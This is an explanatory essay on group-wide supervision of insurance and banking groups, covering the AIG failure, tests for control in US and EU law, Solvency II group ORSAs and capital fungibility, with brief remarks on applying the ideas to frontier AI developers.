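# Group-wide risk assessment and supervisory colleges, from insurers and banks to frontier AI developers

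## Why assess risk for a whole group as well as for each company in it?

Large insurers and banks are rarely single companies. An insurance group may have a holding company at the top, dozens of insurers beneath it in different countries, and businesses that sell no insurance, such as asset managers or aircraft lessors. Group-wide risk assessment means examining the risks and capital of all these companies together. Financial authorities had principles for it before the 2008 crisis and tightened them afterwards. It could also be a model for frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several of these developers are groups too.

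Each company in a group is a separate legal entity, which means it owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. A company that controls another is its parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same owner controls both. Most companies also have limited liability, so their shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. This applies to a parent as a shareholder, so if a subsidiary fails, its creditors ordinarily cannot collect from the parent unless the parent has promised to pay.

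Prudential supervisors are the public authorities that monitor the solvency of banks and insurers. They license firms, set minimum levels of capital, inspect the books and can order a firm to change how it operates. Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before customers suffer any. Each licence belongs to one legal entity, and the supervisor's powers usually apply to the licence holder, so supervisors naturally oversee each company separately, which they call solo supervision.

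Minimum capital rules are mostly formulas that apply to every insurer alike. An own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA, adds the insurer's own judgement. The insurer identifies the risks it runs, including those the formula leaves out, and estimates how much capital it would need to bear them in normal and bad conditions. It then compares that estimate with the capital it has and gives the result to its supervisor. An ORSA can cover one company (a solo ORSA) or every company in a group (a group ORSA). The argument for a group ORSA is that solo assessments miss some risks even when every one of them is competent.

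### What solo accounts miss

In the simplest case, two companies in a group count the same capital. Suppose a parent raises 100 from outside investors, keeps 40 in cash and spends 60 on new shares in its subsidiary.

| | Parent alone | Subsidiary alone | Sum of the two | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Shares in the subsidiary | 60 | none | 60 | none |
| Capital | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 |

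Both solo accounts are correct, but together they show 160 of capital when investors supplied only 100. Suppose the parent's own business loses 50 and the subsidiary's business loses 55. The group has then lost 105, more than the 100 it had. Each company still looks safe when assessed separately, because the parent has 100 against a loss of 50 and the subsidiary has 60 against a loss of 55. But the subsidiary's loss reduces the parent's shares in it from 60 to 5, so the parent has only those shares and 40 in cash, which can't cover its own loss of 50. Subtracting the parent's 60 of shares from the total of 160 gives the group's actual starting capital of 100 and would have exposed the problem.

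The problem is worse if the parent borrowed the 60. The subsidiary still shows 60 of capital, but the group owes all of it to a lender. Supervisors knew about this well before 2008. The Joint Forum, which brought together the international standard-setting bodies for banking, securities and insurance, included techniques for detecting this kind of "excessive gearing" in its 1999 principles.

Losses can also spread from one company in a group to another, because the companies lend to one another and guarantee one another's debts. A parent that guarantees a subsidiary's debts gives up the protection of limited liability for those debts, and the guarantee may barely show in the parent's accounts until someone calls on it. In a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, supervisors described such exposures as "avenues of contagion". They did not propose banning them, since companies often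 form groups for the savings that come from moving money and risk between them.

A group may also include companies that no supervisor licenses. If the rules bar an insurer from a line of business, or make it expensive, an unlicensed sister company can take it on, backed by a guarantee from the parent. The Joint Forum (2012) revised its principles partly to remove supervisory "blind spots" around such companies. Under BIS guidance, supervisors who lack direct authority over an entity can still consider its risks when they assess the group.

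Concentrations of risk are harder to spot because each company's exposure may be acceptably small for that company. Suppose one subsidiary insures houses along a stretch of coast, another holds mortgages there, and a third has lent to the local builder. A single hurricane would hit all three, and each may also be counting on help from the same parent. This is why the Joint Forum's *Principles for the supervision of financial conglomerates* include stress tests for the whole group, in which the group's managers work out what one bad event would do to every company at once.

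### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG) had all of these problems at once. It was the world's largest insurance organisation, with over $1 trillion in assets and customers in more than 130 countries. In *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, Peirce (2014) counted more than 400 supervisors, at home and abroad, for a group of over 200 subsidiaries. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the financial rescue programme, gives a detailed account of what went wrong in its *June Oversight Report* (2010).

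The trouble began in AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that was not an insurer. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a particular debt goes into default. From 2004 it sold them on securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans, many of which had been made to subprime borrowers. State insurance regulators had no authority over the subsidiary. Its customers trusted it because its parent guaranteed its obligations and had the highest possible credit rating until 2005.

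Managers at the unit thought losses close to impossible and never hedged more than a small part of the risk. The unit did not book a loss from an actual default until the end of 2008, but its managers had not modelled demands for collateral. The contracts obliged the unit to hand over cash if the market value of the mortgage securities fell, or if either the securities or AIG lost their credit rating. Demands for cash started in the summer of 2007, and by the end of September 2008 the unit had posted about $32 billion on this one portfolio. The Panel attributed the losses to 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts. The unit had contributed 7 percent of the group's net income in 2006.

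Meanwhile AIG's life insurers were lending out their bonds. The borrowers, mostly banks and brokers, left cash as security and could ask for it back at short notice, so a lender normally keeps that cash in something safe and easy to sell. An AIG affiliate ran the programme for all the participating insurers and made the investment decisions in their place. From late 2005 the affiliate put much of the cash into mortgage securities. The programme's American pool peaked at $76 billion in 2007, with 60 percent of it in those securities.

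In December 2005, AIG Financial Products decided to stop writing new swaps on subprime mortgages because it thought lending standards had slipped. At about the same time, its sister companies were starting to buy investments tied to subprime mortgages. The Panel saw this as a failure of enterprise-wide risk management. It added that nobody could have known AIG's total exposure without working out how the two positions would move together.

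State insurance regulators saw part of this. New York's regulator noticed the mortgage securities in mid-2006 but raised no objection because they had top ratings. Texas, which coordinated the supervision of AIG's American life insurers, found them in mid-2007. The states then pressed AIG to wind the programme down, and it had shrunk to $58 billion by September 2008. For extra safety, the parent guaranteed the pool against realised losses, eventually up to $5 billion. But the parent also backed Financial Products, so two sets of creditors were relying on the same money, much as two accounts rely on the same 60 in the invented example. In August 2008 the regulators asked AIG's managers to come to their next quarterly meeting ready to discuss the parent's liquidity, but the rescue happened before that meeting.

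The states never carried out a consolidated review of all AIG's insurers, many of which held shares in one another and counted them as regulatory capital. Some market observers also told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG set aside slightly too little for future claims in each subsidiary, and that these shortfalls were too small to matter individually but added up to a significant amount in the group's accounts.

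The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, did have the whole group in its remit. It supervised AIG's holding company because AIG owned a small savings bank, with 0.14 percent of the group's assets. The OTS saw its task as protecting that bank. It generally relied on other supervisors for the subsidiaries they covered, which doesn't work for a subsidiary that has no other supervisor. In January 2007 the French banking authority accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor under European Union rules. European regulators then left the London-based Financial Products alone, except where its business involved a French bank that it owned.

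Accounts differ on how much the OTS could have done. OTS staff told the Panel that the swaps lay outside their authority. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), a separate official inquiry, was skeptical. According to its *September 2008* chapter, the agency had lobbied to become AIG's consolidated supervisor and eventually examined the unit. OTS examiners concluded in July 2007 that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure, a week before the bank Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral.

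On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which set off more collateral calls. Worried borrowers in the lending programme also demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave AIG an $85 billion credit line. Total government assistance later reached $182 billion.

Which activity did the damage? The Panel called Financial Products the primary cause and thought its losses would probably have sunk AIG on their own, with securities lending making a private rescue or an orderly bankruptcy much harder. For Peirce, lending was an equally big part of the story, and the standard account barely mentions it, although it exposed AIG's regulated life insurers to great risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* lists the two side by side. New York's insurance department maintained that the lending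 losses alone would not have made the insurers insolvent, since the insurers and the parent had enough assets between them. The Panel's reply was that this assumes Financial Products did not need the parent's assets. (The department later said that the insurers could have managed without the parent.)

This dispute affects what lesson to draw from AIG. If the swaps alone caused AIG's trouble, the remedy is to supervise the unregulated affiliate. If securities lending mattered as much, then licensed and closely supervised companies were in trouble too, which strengthens the case for looking across the whole group. Peirce drew neither conclusion. She thought AIG needed better risk management, and that letting it fail would have taught that lesson better than another regulator could. The Panel did not endorse her remedy, but it too doubted that the OTS or a more coherent regulatory structure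 could have prevented a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers did not understand. AIG is therefore good evidence that company-by-company supervision missed the danger, but much weaker evidence that a group-wide assessment would have caught it, because the OTS already had a group-wide remit.

### Why the single company still matters

Each company still needs its own assessment, because people have claims on individual companies, not on the group. A policyholder, for example, has a contract with one insurer, and a depositor has an account at one bank.

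In the earlier example, the parent has 40 in cash and 60 in its subsidiary. If the subsidiary loses 70, the group's consolidated accounts still show 30. But the subsidiary had only 60, so it is 10 short, and limited liability allows the parent to keep its 40 instead of covering the shortfall. If it does, the subsidiary's customers go unpaid while the group accounts look healthy, and a supervisor who had looked only at the group would have falsely reassured them.

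At AIG the barrier worked in the other direction. Regulated insurers held most of the group's cash and liquid assets, and the FCIC chapter explains that their regulators restricted transfers to the parent. On 12 September AIG's executives told Federal Reserve officials that the parent had $8 billion in cash and might have to pay out $18.6 billion within a week. New York's governor was prepared to let the insurers transfer $20 billion to the parent, but the transfer never took place. The restrictions seemed to threaten the parent's survival, but they existed to protect policyholders, whose money would otherwise have gone to meet the debts of Financial Products.

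A group regime therefore has to supplement solo supervision. *ICP 23 Group-wide Supervision*, the international standard for insurers from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), places the group as a whole under supervision and adds that not every requirement for a single insurer should apply to the group or to its other members.

### Who is in, who reports, who reviews

Any group-wide regime has to settle which companies belong to the group. Supervisors usually start with the consolidated accounts, then add companies that matter because of risk or control, under legal tests that vary by jurisdiction. Including only AIG's licensed insurers would have left out AIG Financial Products. Under the IAIS standard, supervisors may not leave a company out of the group merely because they lack power over it. They are to use their power over the regulated companies, or work through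 other supervisors, to get a similar result.

Group-wide assessment also requires someone to report for the group. A group is not itself a legal entity and cannot owe a duty, so the law has to give that duty to a company within it or a person above it. Under the IAIS standard, the head of the group is expected to provide information. In model legislation, American insurance commissioners chose the "ultimate controlling person", whoever is at the top of the chain of control. The trade journal Carrier Management described that legislation as a response to the AIG bailout in particular.

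Reviewing the result is probably the hardest part, because it takes legal authority, enough expertise to understand the riskiest business in the group, and information that other supervisors hold. Supervisors of cross-border groups share that information in a supervisory college, a standing forum for the authorities concerned. At the November 2007 meeting of AIG's college, the Texas regulators described what they had found in the securities lending programme, including $1 billion of unrealised losses. They raised it privately with the OTS afterwards, but the OTS did not follow up with them.

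## How do regulators decide which companies belong to the group?

AIG Financial Products was clearly part of AIG's group because AIG owned it. Other relationships are less clear. An investor may hold a tenth of an insurer's shares and have two seats on its board, or own no shares and manage the insurer's investments under a contract. Regulators usually decide these cases by asking who has control, roughly the power to direct how a company operates.

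### The American presumption of control

States make insurance law in the United States, but they generally follow model acts from their regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021) defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. The definition excludes power that comes only from an ordinary commercial contract for goods or non-management services, or only from holding an office, so a chief executive does not control a company merely by running it.

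This kind of power can be hard to prove, so the act presumes control wherever a person owns, or can vote, at least 10 percent of another's voting securities. Investors acting in concert count as one person, so three with 4 percent each would exceed the threshold. Securities that convert into voting shares count too. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, regulators generally calculate the 10 percent on a fully diluted basis, as if every holder had already converted. Suppose an insurer has 100 voting shares, and an investor holds 9 of them plus notes that convert into 20 new ones. If nobody else has convertible notes, the investor's stake is 29 shares out of 120, or about 24 percent.

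An investor over the threshold can rebut the presumption by filing a disclaimer of affiliation. The NAIC (2021) requires the filing to disclose every material relationship between the investor and the insurer, and the basis for denying affiliation. The disclaimer is granted automatically unless the commissioner, the state's chief insurance regulator, rejects it within 30 days of receiving a complete filing. If the commissioner rejects it, the investor can demand a hearing. Under Iowa's rules (Iowa Legislature, 2024), an investor can also file before taking a planned step, to establish that the step would not give it control.

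Treating silence as approval favours the investor when a department is short of staff. An investor whose disclaimer succeeds does not have to register with the insurer's group or file the annual enterprise risk report. Its contracts with the insurer are also exempt from the special standards for dealings between affiliates, unless another link makes the two companies affiliates.

An investor with a stake below 10 percent can still be part of the group. The commissioner can find that control exists in fact, after giving the parties notice and a chance to be heard and making specific findings. The threshold therefore mostly determines the burden of proof, which falls on the investor above 10 percent and on the regulator below it.

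### Parents, participations and influence in Europe

The European Union's insurance directive, Solvency II, has no such presumption at 10 percent. A buyer needs a supervisor's approval at that level, but approval does not make it part of the group. A "parent undertaking" is a company that holds most of the votes in another, is a shareholder that can appoint or remove most of its board, or has a contractual right to dominate it. A "participation" is a holding of at least 20 percent of the votes or capital. An insurer with a participation in another insurer comes under group supervision even if it has far too little influence to control that insurer. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) reproduces the article containing this rule as *Cases of application of group supervision*.

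Supervisors can go beyond these definitions. If they believe a parent effectively exercises "dominant influence" over a company, they must treat that company as its subsidiary, whatever the shareholding. If they find the weaker "significant influence", they must treat even a small holding as a participation. Mutual insurers (which belong to their members) can also form a group without shareholdings. Under the directive's definition, which EIOPA reproduces, they do so if they have strong and lasting financial relationships and one of them dominates the others through centralised coordination.

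The two systems can give different answers about the same holding. Suppose one insurer invests in another:

| Holding in the other insurer | American model act | Solvency II |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent, no other rights | No presumption of control | No participation |
| 8 percent, plus a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive | No presumption, but the commissioner may find control in fact | Too small for a participation, but supervisors may find significant or dominant influence |
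| 15 percent, no other rights | Presumption of control, which the investor can rebut | No participation unless supervisors find significant influence |
| 25 percent, no other rights | Presumption of control, which the investor can rebut | Participation |

A 25 percent holding is enough to place the European investor in the group, whereas the American investor can still avoid inclusion by showing that it doesn't actually control the company.

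The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) revised these rules, with effect from 30 January 2027. *Solvency II* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes an additional "anti-avoidance" power to designate as a parent any company that exercises dominant influence. The 2009 directive already had a dominant-influence test, but the revision also extends supervisors' power to identify companies that form a group in practice, as the European Commission explains in its supplementary regulation. That regulation gives supervisors more detailed criteria for detecting influence and for recognising companies under unified management, according to Ganado Advocates' *European Commission adopts new Solvency II technical standards on group identification*.

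### Finding the head of the group

Under Insurance Core Principle 23, the international standard, supervisors first list every insurer in the corporate structure, then every entity that controls those insurers. If only one entity controls them, it is the head of the group. If several do, supervisors pick one, such as the entity with the greatest control over the insurance business. The group consists of the head and everything it controls, including companies that sell no insurance. The IAIS also tells supervisors to look beyond the accounts for common directors, membership rights in a mutual, involvement in policy-making and material transactions.

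More detailed rules apply to "internationally active" groups, which write premiums in at least three jurisdictions, write at least a tenth of their premiums abroad, and have at least $50 billion in assets or $10 billion in premiums. For these groups, supervisors also consider operational control. A company has operational control over another if it can in practice, "whether or not a legal right exists", do things such as choose the other company's directors, influence its investment plans or set its risk policies. An insurer can therefore head a group because it runs another insurer that it does not own.

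The head of the group can be a company below the very top. In a conglomerate that makes steel and also sells insurance, it could be the holding company for the insurance business. Supervisors have to choose a higher company as the head if a non-insurance company higher up, or elsewhere in the conglomerate, endangers the insurers. Under the standard, a company does so if it has a link to the insurers, other than an investment, that could harm them, and if there are no adequate safeguards against that harm. AIG Financial Products would probably have met both conditions, since it and the insurers' lending programme relied on guarantees from the same parent.

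If the supervisors involved cannot agree, the group-wide supervisor decides and must explain its choice of group head to the supervisory college. The group-wide supervisor may also need information from companies outside the group, including significant owners and anyone with significant influence, although it does not have to supervise them directly. The IAIS can't compel any of this, because its standard takes effect through national law. A supervisor whose law covers only majority owners will therefore struggle to apply the idea of operational control to anyone else.

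### Leaving a company out

Supervisors can exclude some companies in the group from group supervision. The IAIS standard allows this for companies whose risks are negligible or that would be impractical to supervise, as long as supervisors review the decision regularly. European group supervisors decide case by case under EIOPA's *Scope of group supervision*. They can exclude a company if legal obstacles outside the EU prevent them from getting the necessary information, if the company is of negligible interest, or if including it would be inappropriate or misleading.

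Excluding a single company can end group supervision. If a group consists of one insurer and its holding company, for example, excluding the holding company leaves no group to supervise. The revised directive allows exclusions that would have this effect, or that would remove the ultimate parent, only in exceptional circumstances. The group supervisor must first consult the other supervisors and EIOPA, then justify the decision to EIOPA and reassess it at least once a year, according to EIOPA's (2025) consultation on guidelines.

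EIOPA published the final guidelines on 5 December 2025. Its *Final Report on Guidelines on exclusions from scope of group supervision* (2025) confirms that exclusions will be restricted to exceptional, justified cases from 30 January 2027. In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) said it wanted consistent practice across Europe and similar protection for all policyholders.

EIOPA meant the exception to be narrow. Its *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Guidelines on exclusion of undertakings* (April 2025) would rule out any exclusion that ends group supervision if the company has material transactions with the group's insurers, coordinates their financial or investment decisions, or has significant influence over their operations. Legal obstacles to sharing information would justify exclusion only if the company is small, its home supervisor has signed no suitable information-sharing agreement,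 and the insurers' ORSAs and solvency figures already reflect the risks it poses. Even then, the supervisor should first consider negotiating an agreement.

The draft would also let a supervisor exclude the ultimate parent and supervise the group from one level down. The supervisor could do this only if all the relevant risks showed up at that lower level and it had enough information about the parent's dealings with the insurers. EIOPA can't force national authorities to follow its guidelines, but they must make every effort to comply and give EIOPA their reasons if they don't.

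### Control by contract

Private-equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy companies and later sell them, have become interested in insurers as a steady source of cash to invest. A firm may own slightly less than 10 percent of an insurer and also earn fees for managing the insurer's assets. Its shareholding is too small to create a presumption of control, but as manager it could be making the insurer's most important financial decisions.

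In 2022, the NAIC adopted a list of 13 regulatory considerations for insurers owned by private equity firms. The NAIC warned that a party owning less than 10 percent of an insurer can still control it through board representation, unusual rights for a minority investor, or an investment management agreement. Regulators should be suspicious of an agreement that gives the manager excessive discretion or would be expensive for the insurer to end. The list is a guide for regulators and does not change the legal definition of control.

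Minority vetoes are especially hard to classify because the American definition of control requires power to direct management, and a veto only lets an investor block decisions. A veto over selling the company is therefore weak evidence of control, but a veto over the annual budget and the choice of chief executive is probably much stronger, since managers then have to make proposals the investor will accept.

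If the manager is an affiliate, the NAIC model act regulates its contract with the insurer. The contract's terms and fees must be fair and reasonable, and the insurer owns any of its records that the affiliate holds. If the insurer's finances become hazardous, the commissioner can require a deposit or bond, worth up to one year of the contract's value, to make sure the affiliate's services continue. The NAIC's drafting note expressly includes investment portfolio management among these services. These rules do not apply if the manager is not an affiliate, so a regulator worried about the fees must first show that control exists.

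The NAIC is now considering a way around this for reciprocal exchanges. In these exchanges, policyholders insure one another, and a separate company, the attorney-in-fact, runs the business for a fee. A shareholding test is of little use here because the attorney-in-fact's power comes from its contract. In July 2026, the NAIC's *Reciprocal Exchanges (E) Working Group* (2026) took up a draft that would name attorney-in-fact contracts in the definition of control. The working group's instructions also call for fair fees "regardless of definitions of control and affiliation", with a ceiling of cost plus a reasonable profit. Wisconsin's commissioner said that the model act already required fair fees and that the new text would only make this explicit. If adopted, the draft would let regulators oversee a dependent relationship directly, without waiting for a dispute about control.

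Private equity has a smaller share of the European market. Claims Journal's *Insurers Acting Like Banks Must Grasp Loan Risk, EIOPA Says* (2026) put it at 2.4 percent, though above 15 percent in Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. In draft guidelines, EIOPA urged caution about excluding a private-equity parent from supervision, because the parent may change the insurer's investment strategy against policyholders' interests or drain its cash to service the debt from the purchase. EIOPA (2026) then consulted on a supervisory statement covering both acquisitions and later supervision. The statement is meant to give national supervisors a common approach and will create no new rules for the buyers, according to Paperjam's *Eiopa tightens oversight of private equity in the insurance sector*.

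### A nonprofit or trust at the top

A chain of ownership can also end in an organisation that nobody owns, as it does at some AI developers. Under the American act, associations and trusts are "persons", so either can be the ultimate controlling person. Regulators can apply the 10 percent presumption to a trust's shares in the company below it, but not to the trust itself if it has no voting securities.

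Individual trustees probably do not count as controllers, because their power comes from their office, but a founder who can dismiss them might. Special shares can give a trust the right to elect most of a company's board even if the trust owns only a tiny part of the company's value. A regulator would then have to consider whether the trust controls the company in fact, rather than rely on its economic stake.

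### Dependence without ownership

An insurer may also rely on a company that has no influence over how the insurer operates. If a cloud provider's systems fail, insurers that use it may be unable to pay claims, but the provider is not their affiliate. The American definition of control deliberately excludes ordinary service contracts, and a European supervisor would struggle to show that such a contract creates dominant influence.

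Financial regulators have long dealt with suppliers through outsourcing rules, which bind the customer. Under Solvency II, an insurer that outsources an activity remains fully responsible for it. The insurer must notify its supervisor before outsourcing a critical function, and its contract must give the supervisor access to the supplier's data and premises. If the supplier does not cooperate, the supervisor can press the insurer to change the contract or end it. That may achieve little if the supplier is much larger than the insurer or has few competitors. The rules also apply to each customer separately, so they can miss the danger when hundreds of firms depend on the same supplier.

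The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, adds direct oversight of critical technology suppliers. EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities markets choose the suppliers together. They consider how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are and how easily those customers could switch. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can't designate a company that supplies only its own group, so group supervision still covers an insurer's in-house technology subsidiary.

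Each designated supplier has a Lead Overseer, the one of the three authorities responsible for the largest share of the supplier's financial customers by assets. The Lead Overseer can demand information, investigate and inspect. If a supplier refuses, the Lead Overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can recommend that the supplier fix a weakness but can't order it to, and the supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not. As a last resort, national authorities can make the supplier's financial customers suspend or end their use of the service.

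Under DORA, European financial firms may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The subsidiary gives the Lead Overseer a company within its jurisdiction. The Lead Overseer can inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object.

The United Kingdom's critical third parties regime goes further on paper. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier and direct it to act or to stop acting. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require the supplier to report incidents, test its resilience and submit an annual self-assessment. They cover only the supplier's services to the financial sector. The regulators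 can use these powers only after the Treasury designates a supplier. By January 2026 it had not designated any, so the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed it to start that year.

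## How does a group ORSA work in Europe?

In the EU, every insurer carries out an ORSA for itself, and the company at the head of an insurance group carries out another for the whole group. The rules are in Solvency II (the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009). Article 45 covers the assessment of a single insurer, and Article 246(4) extends it to groups.

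### What the assessment contains

Under Article 45, an insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other protection it needs against all its material risks. It also checks that it will keep meeting its regulatory capital requirements and that it sets aside enough money for future claims. Finally, it considers whether its business fits the assumptions behind its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the directive's main capital requirement.

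An insurer calculates its SCR with a standard formula or with its own model, which its supervisor has to approve. The standard formula may omit, overstate or understate one of the insurer's risks. If the difference is significant, the insurer can take less risk, apply to use its own figures in parts of the formula, or develop its own model.

Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since January 2016, insurers choose their own method. According to EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which explains the guidelines, suitable methods range from simple stress tests to elaborate capital models. The assessment has to include risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to the insurer's reputation. Besides holding capital against these risks, an insurer can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or reduce them in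 other ways, as long as it explains its choice.

The insurer projects its needs at least as far ahead as its business plan. It repeats the assessment at least once a year, and immediately after a significant change in its risks, such as when it starts a new line of business. Its board has to steer the work and challenge the results, and the insurer has to use the results to plan its capital, business and products. EIOPA warned that producing a report or filling in templates would not be enough.

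An insurer's ORSA figure can exceed its SCR even when the formula does not understate its risks. The insurer may want a high credit rating, which takes more capital, or it may be planning over a longer period. Comparing the two totals is therefore unlikely to settle whether the formula fits, so the insurer also has to compare the assumptions behind them.

Insurers complained in the 2014 consultation that the documentation and stress tests went beyond what the law required. EIOPA replied that planning for future developments requires analysing scenarios, including very unfavourable ones. It conceded that a small insurer with simple risks should not need an assessment more complex than its SCR calculation.

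### Who assesses the group

Article 246(4) requires the holding company or "participating" insurer at the head of the group to carry out the group ORSA. That company must get the information it needs from the other members and make sure the results are reliable. The group supervisor then reviews the assessment.

Under EIOPA's guidelines, the group ORSA must cover the material risks from every company in the group, including those that don't have to produce an ORSA themselves. An unregulated company has no solo supervisor, but its risks belong in the group's assessment if the company is within the scope of group supervision. A European equivalent of AIG Financial Products would fall into this category. The head of the group also has to consider what each unregulated company does, because some holding companies set the strategy for every company below them and others only hold shares.

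Insurers outside the EU do not have to produce a European ORSA either. The head of the group still has to include their risks and treat them the same way as risks from its European business. This can be difficult, because local law may prevent a subsidiary from sharing information or the information may arrive late. The group ORSA has to take account of these obstacles.

Some risks exist only because companies belong to a group. EIOPA lists contagion from one company to another, loans and outsourcing between members, concentrations of risk, and the group's complexity. It also lists internal reinsurance, in which one member insures another. Suppose a German subsidiary passes most of its storm risk to a sister company in Ireland. The German company's position improves, but the group still bears the whole loss if a storm comes.

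Each subsidiary also has to consider group risks in its own ORSA if they could materially affect it. The German company would have to assess whether its Irish sister company could pay after a bad storm. The group ORSA would cover the same dependence, but with a focus on the possible effects on the group rather than on the German company's policyholders.

### Why a group needs less capital than its members

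A group's SCR is usually smaller than the sum of its insurers' SCRs. The main reason is diversification, since the insurers are unlikely to suffer their worst losses at the same time. If a group calculates its solvency from consolidated accounts, Article 246(4) obliges the head of the group to give the supervisor "a proper understanding" of the difference. (The alternative method adds up the companies' separate requirements, so it gives no credit for diversification between them.)

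An invented example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Three insurers, A, B and C, need 100, 60 and 40 of capital, or 200 in total. Suppose the group combines these figures in the way the standard formula combines different kinds of risk, using a correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the companies' losses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together. With the same correlation between each pair of insurers, the group needs:

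√(100² + 60² + 40² + 2ρ(100×60 + 100×40 + 60×40)) = √(15,200 + 24,800ρ)

If ρ is 1, the group needs the full 200. If ρ is about 0.42, the group needs 160, so diversification saves 40. If the group assumes 0.42 but the true value is 0.7, it needs about 180, and the actual saving is about 20, half of what it claimed. A real group applies its formula or model to consolidated data instead of combining company totals, but it still has to make assumptions about which losses occur together.

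Assumptions about diversification are most dangerous when two businesses look unrelated but aren't, as with AIG's credit default swaps and its securities lending. EIOPA therefore expects groups to examine in their ORSA whether the diversification they assume is reasonable given their actual risks.

In the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2019)292* (2019), a review of group supervision, EIOPA reported that groups' explanations of the difference varied widely in quality and detail, and blamed the lack of a common template. Some national supervisors opposed full standardisation because they thought a template would miss what was particular to each group. Both could be right, because a template would make groups easier to compare but might miss a group's most important assumption if no other group makes it.

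### Capital that cannot move

Diversification reduces the capital the group needs as a whole, but each insurer still has to meet its own requirement. Suppose insurers A, B and C hold 110, 90 and 45 of capital. Their parent has no other assets or debts, and none of the capital is counted twice. B has 30 more than it needs, but 20 of that has to stay in B, perhaps because its local supervisor restricts payments to the parent. C then loses 30.

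| | A | B | C | Sum of the three | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| Capital held at the start | 110 | 90 | 45 | 245 | 245 |
| Capital held after C's loss | 110 | 90 | 15 | 215 | 215 |
| Capital held after all possible transfers | 100 | 80 | 35 | 215 | 215 |

After the loss, the group still holds 215 against a requirement of 160, a surplus of 55. But C has only 15 and needs 40, so it is short by 25. A can spare 10 and B can send the 10 that is free to move, which brings C to 35, still 5 short.

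Excluding B's trapped 20 from the group's total would not reveal the shortfall, because the group would still have 195 against a requirement of 160. Diversification accounts for 40 of the group's apparent surplus, and the group cannot send that benefit to C. The three insurers together hold only 15 more than the sum of their separate requirements, and 20 of what they hold cannot leave B.

The rescue also uses up A's entire margin. If A then had a small loss of its own, it would fall below its requirement, and the free part of B's surplus would already be gone.

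Under EIOPA's guidelines, the head of the group has to record where capital is available and whether it is transferable and fungible. Capital is transferable if the group can move it to another company, and fungible if it can absorb any kind of loss, wherever in the group it occurs. The record must also describe any planned transfer that would materially affect a company, and its consequences. The guidelines call for special attention to both properties for business outside Europe.

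The group in the example could try to raise the missing 5 from outside investors. EIOPA expects an insurer that relies on raising capital to consider the state of the markets, its dependence on particular investors or on other members of its group, and the possibility that other companies will be trying to raise money at the same time. C's loss would be easier to cover in an ordinary year than in a crisis, when A and B might also be in trouble.

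### One document for several assessments

Separate ORSAs produce a lot of overlapping paperwork. The head of the group sends a group report to the group supervisor, and each subsidiary sends its own supervisor a solo report that cross-references the group report. Article 246(4) allows a single ORSA document instead, covering the group and some or all of its subsidiaries for the same date and period.

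The head of the group has to apply for permission. Under EIOPA's guidelines, the application lists the subsidiaries the document covers and gives the reasons for choosing them. It describes how each subsidiary's board takes part in the assessment and approves the outcome. It also explains how the group supervisor can separate the individual assessments for the other supervisors, and which translations they will need.

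The group supervisor consults the college before deciding and has to take its members' views and reservations into account. The decision remains the group supervisor's, and a host supervisor has no veto under this article. If the group supervisor agrees, the group sends the document to all the supervisors concerned at the same time. A host supervisor can request a translation of the part about its local company.

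Large insurers had hoped that an assessment at group level would be enough, but EIOPA ended any remaining optimism about this, as Insurance Day's *Eiopa tells firms ORSA must be at individual company level* reported. EIOPA refused partly for legal reasons. Under Article 246(4), a subsidiary covered by the single document must still meet the requirements of Article 45, and EIOPA can issue guidelines on the directive but can't waive it.

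EIOPA also requires each subsidiary's results to be separately identifiable for a practical reason, so that the subsidiary's own supervisor can review them. In the example, if the report had only group figures, C's supervisor would see a surplus of 55 and not the shortfall. EIOPA also thought it "absolutely necessary" for every insurer's board to understand that insurer's risks and the capital they require. A subsidiary's board might never work these out if head office did it for everyone.

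The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, took the same position. Under its *Single group own risk and solvency assessment report* (2018), published while the UK was in the EU, a group applied for a modification of a PRA rule. The PRA consulted the college and expected the document to cover each insurer in enough detail to satisfy Article 45 for that insurer. To renew an approval, a group whose circumstances had not materially changed also had to confirm this in a signed statement.

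The single document therefore saves some duplicate writing and filing, but the assessments must still be done. It may even require more coordination, because every company it covers has to work to the same date and, as EIOPA notes, use highly consistent processes.

### Company rules applied to a group

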